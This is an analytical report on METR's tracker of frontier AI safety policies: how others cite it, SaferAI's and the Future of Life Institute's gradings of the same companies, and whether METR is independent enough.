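In the introduction to version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic explains why it changed course. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk depends on all developers. It fears that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace, which is also the concern behind METR's escape clause of 2023. It would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic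 adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The more ambitious measures are recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

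Anthropic also has new obligations to publish Risk Reports on its models, which it aims to submit to outside review, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says the roadmap's goals are public targets on which it will grade itself, not hard commitments.

The size of this change depends partly on how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is true, but under version 2.2 Anthropic would have had to change the policy publicly before continuing to train in those circumstances. With version 3, it made the change before any such situation arose.

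Anthropic has also greatly raised its threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.2 based it on the work of an entry-level researcher. In version 3.4, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which mitigations will be needed for safety. METR's original idea was to write both down in advance.

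If METR repeated its comparison, the counts might not reflect any of this, because Anthropic still has thresholds and some conditional commitments, and METR has accepted passages as thin as Nvidia's. METR's tracker now covers version 3 of Anthropic's policy, but the Common Elements report still quotes version 2.2. Other excerpts in the report are probably out of date too, since the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

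## How have others used METR's material, and what do they say it misses?

Researchers mostly cite METR to say how many companies have a safety policy, or to show that the policies share a structure. Those who want to assess the quality of the policies have had to devise their own methods.

### Who cites the numbers

METR's count reached governments through the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and over thirty countries help advise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that at least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks, over half of them in 2025. They cite METR's tracker for the "over half" figure, and the twelve companies they count are the ones on METR's list.

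They also cite METR on how the frameworks vary and on companies' planned responses, which range from restricting access to pausing development. But the reference is to a METR pilot study on a different subject, forecasting the effects of faster AI research. They probably meant the Common Elements report.

In the full report of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that twelve companies "published or updated" frameworks during 2025. METR's records suggest that ten did, since Magic and Naver had published their policies in 2024 and METR's December list shows no update to either. METR may have missed something, but more likely the report counted every company that had a policy, not just those that published or updated one that year.

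Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) use METR's comparison to argue that China should require safety policies from frontier developers. They presented their paper, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, at a conference in June 2026. They cite METR's December report to show that twelve companies already have such policies, and for the claim that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories "failed to honor their commitment".

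METR never gave the figure eight. It reported that twenty companies had signed and twelve had published, which leaves eight. Its tracker lists only six companies without a policy and describes IBM and Samsung separately. Counting IBM as a default is fair, but Samsung is a harder case because it did publish something called a safety framework. Counting eight defaults is therefore harsher than METR's own assessment, although two of the paper's authors, Kodama and Michael Chen, also wrote METR's guide to the new laws.

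Zhang and colleagues also describe Chinese efforts that someone using only METR's list would miss. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test models before release and throughout the models' life cycle. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework for other developers. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

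A developer can have made promises without having a policy on METR's list. METR had reason to leave out both documents, since neither is a company's own policy. The documents also don't show that Chinese developers follow through, and Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen had published results from risk evaluations.

Researchers have also kept using the Common Elements report after parts of it went out of date. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists it in its references with an access date of 16 July 2026, nearly five months after Anthropic replaced the policy that METR quotes.

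### Turning different thresholds into one measure

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from METR's finding that nine of twelve policies have capability thresholds. They describe METR's work as a comparison of structure, and ask instead whether the thresholds mean the same thing. An outsider often cannot tell which company's threshold is stricter, or whether a model has crossed one. A company could therefore weaken its threshold and still claim to have commitments like everyone else's.

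Their solution is to translate the thresholds into a common measure. This works best for automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is AI progress at twice its earlier rate, on average, for a year. OpenAI has one at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". Suppose that capabilities normally grow exponentially at a rate r per year, and that both companies start from the same rate. The extra progress, compared with the normal trend, is then:

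- for Anthropic, after one year: e^(2r − r) = e^r
- for OpenAI, after m months: e^((5r − r) × m/12) = e^(rm/3)

If "several months" in OpenAI's threshold means three, both thresholds amount to one extra year of normal progress. If it means six, OpenAI's amounts to two extra years. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard of five times the normal rate of progress for three months. They think Google DeepMind's vaguer wording is compatible with that standard.

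They also try to estimate the extra damage a model would cause through cyberattacks. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI, then add up the differences. They estimate $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, if it were publicly available through an ordinary API. Safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5 per cent of that damage to bring it below $1 billion, a benchmark they take from SB 53.

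They chose most of the inputs themselves and offer the calculation as an illustration. Another weakness is that the total does little to separate a dangerous model from an ordinary one. One input is how often a model completes a simulated attack on a company network, but a model that never completed it would still get a total of about $49.9 billion. Most of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, where the assumed effect of AI is small but the number of attacks is enormous.

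Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to set any number. Their work makes it easier to understand why METR chose only to count and quote, because going further requires assumptions that nobody can yet test well.

### SaferAI's grades for the same policies

Stelling and colleagues, whose study comes from the non-profit SaferAI, took a different approach and graded the text of each policy. They covered the same twelve companies as METR's December edition, including the same version of Anthropic's policy. Their 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four dimensions that count equally:

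- risk identification, meaning how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm
- risk analysis and evaluation, which includes how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk
- risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards and monitoring
- risk governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them

A policy gets 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 25 for limited information, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and up to 100 for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the policies first, and two others reviewed all the scores. They published their reasons for every score, which total more than 100,000 words.

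The table sets their results beside the number of elements METR found in each policy in December 2025.

| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | Overall score | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
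| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The two methods broadly agree. Policies with all nine of METR's elements score at least as high as any policy missing one, and Cohere comes last on both measures. But six companies have all nine elements, so METR's count doesn't distinguish between them, even though Anthropic's score is almost twice Microsoft's. Among the other companies, Magic has more of METR's elements than xAI or Nvidia but a lower score.

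The median score is 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best scores any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these leading practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best is 75 per cent and the median is 20. In risk analysis the combined best is only 39 per cent, so companies have less to copy from each other. No company committed to a process for discovering entirely new kinds of risk.

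The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They draw on practices that aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not measure how much of the danger it has dealt with.

A grade measures how detailed and firm a policy is, which METR's count does not, but it still depends on what the company has written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well by defining a threshold but setting it too high to be useful, and that careful people may disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 per cent or 50. The weighting of the criteria is also a judgement, since someone who cares most about model theft would probably weight them differently.

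They also give an example of a change that a count can miss. xAI's draft policy set specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. METR still counted capability thresholds as present because the final policy contained others. Despite having committed to share test results, xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

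More than one company's conduct has fallen short of its promises. Bengio and colleagues' key update cites work by Wang, Huang and colleagues on AI companies' earlier promises to the White House. In that work, the companies did worst on securing model weights, an element METR finds in eleven of the twelve policies.

### Grading companies as well as documents

The Future of Life Institute looks beyond the policies. Its summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, information sharing and governance. Only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, for which it gave these grades:

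| Grade for safety frameworks | Companies |
|---|---|
| B- | Anthropic |
| C+ | OpenAI |
| C | Google DeepMind |
| C- | Meta |
| D | xAI |
| D- | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud |
| F | DeepSeek, Mistral |

In December 2025, METR listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, as having no policy. Z.ai's grade is only one step below that of xAI, which had a policy, so publishing one made less difference to the grade than METR's two lists might suggest.

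The institute also found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, it lowered the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek and raised only Meta's. A company can get a lower grade in such an index even if its policy still has every element on METR's list.

Graders also disagree with each other. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind ahead. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues say they score only the policies, and that Meta's contains more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two also give credit for things like safety research and model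 cards, so their rankings reflect how companies behave as well as what they promise.

Tyler Johnston made a report card on the Seoul commitments in February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit, when the policies were due. One complaint that week was that some of the new policies had disclaimers allowing a company to abandon its promises if competitors were doing worse or its business would suffer. It is questionable whether such a policy fulfils the Seoul commitments. METR counts it as published, while a grader can take marks off for the disclaimer.

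### Is METR independent enough?

METR has close ties to the companies whose policies it compares. It helped come up with the idea for these policies, and Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's first one as developed in collaboration with METR. In November 2026, METR was still offering on the tracker to help AI companies with their policies. It also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, which requires the company's cooperation. METR therefore has some reason to avoid embarrassing the companies, and a list without grades offends them less than a ranking would.

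METR also seems willing to criticise AI companies. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. Zhang and colleagues quote this and add that the director feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

SE Gyges raised the question of METR's independence in a September 2026 post called *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which concerns METR's audits, not its tracker. An auditor may see things inside a company that the public cannot, so readers have to trust the auditor's account. They need much less trust to use the tracker or the Common Elements report, because anyone who suspects METR of quoting a company too kindly can open the policy and read the passage in context.

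Outside graders also have ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI, for example, helped write G42's policy, which SaferAI ranked third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning, so a sceptical reader can check G42's score criterion by criterion.

Checking METR's quotations cannot show whether METR looked for the right things. It based its original list, in August 2024, on the three policies it then studied, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so these companies were bound to do well. SaferAI's criteria partly test METR's choice because they come from other industries. Anthropic and OpenAI still rank highest under them, but Google DeepMind drops to fifth and scores 12 per cent for governance.
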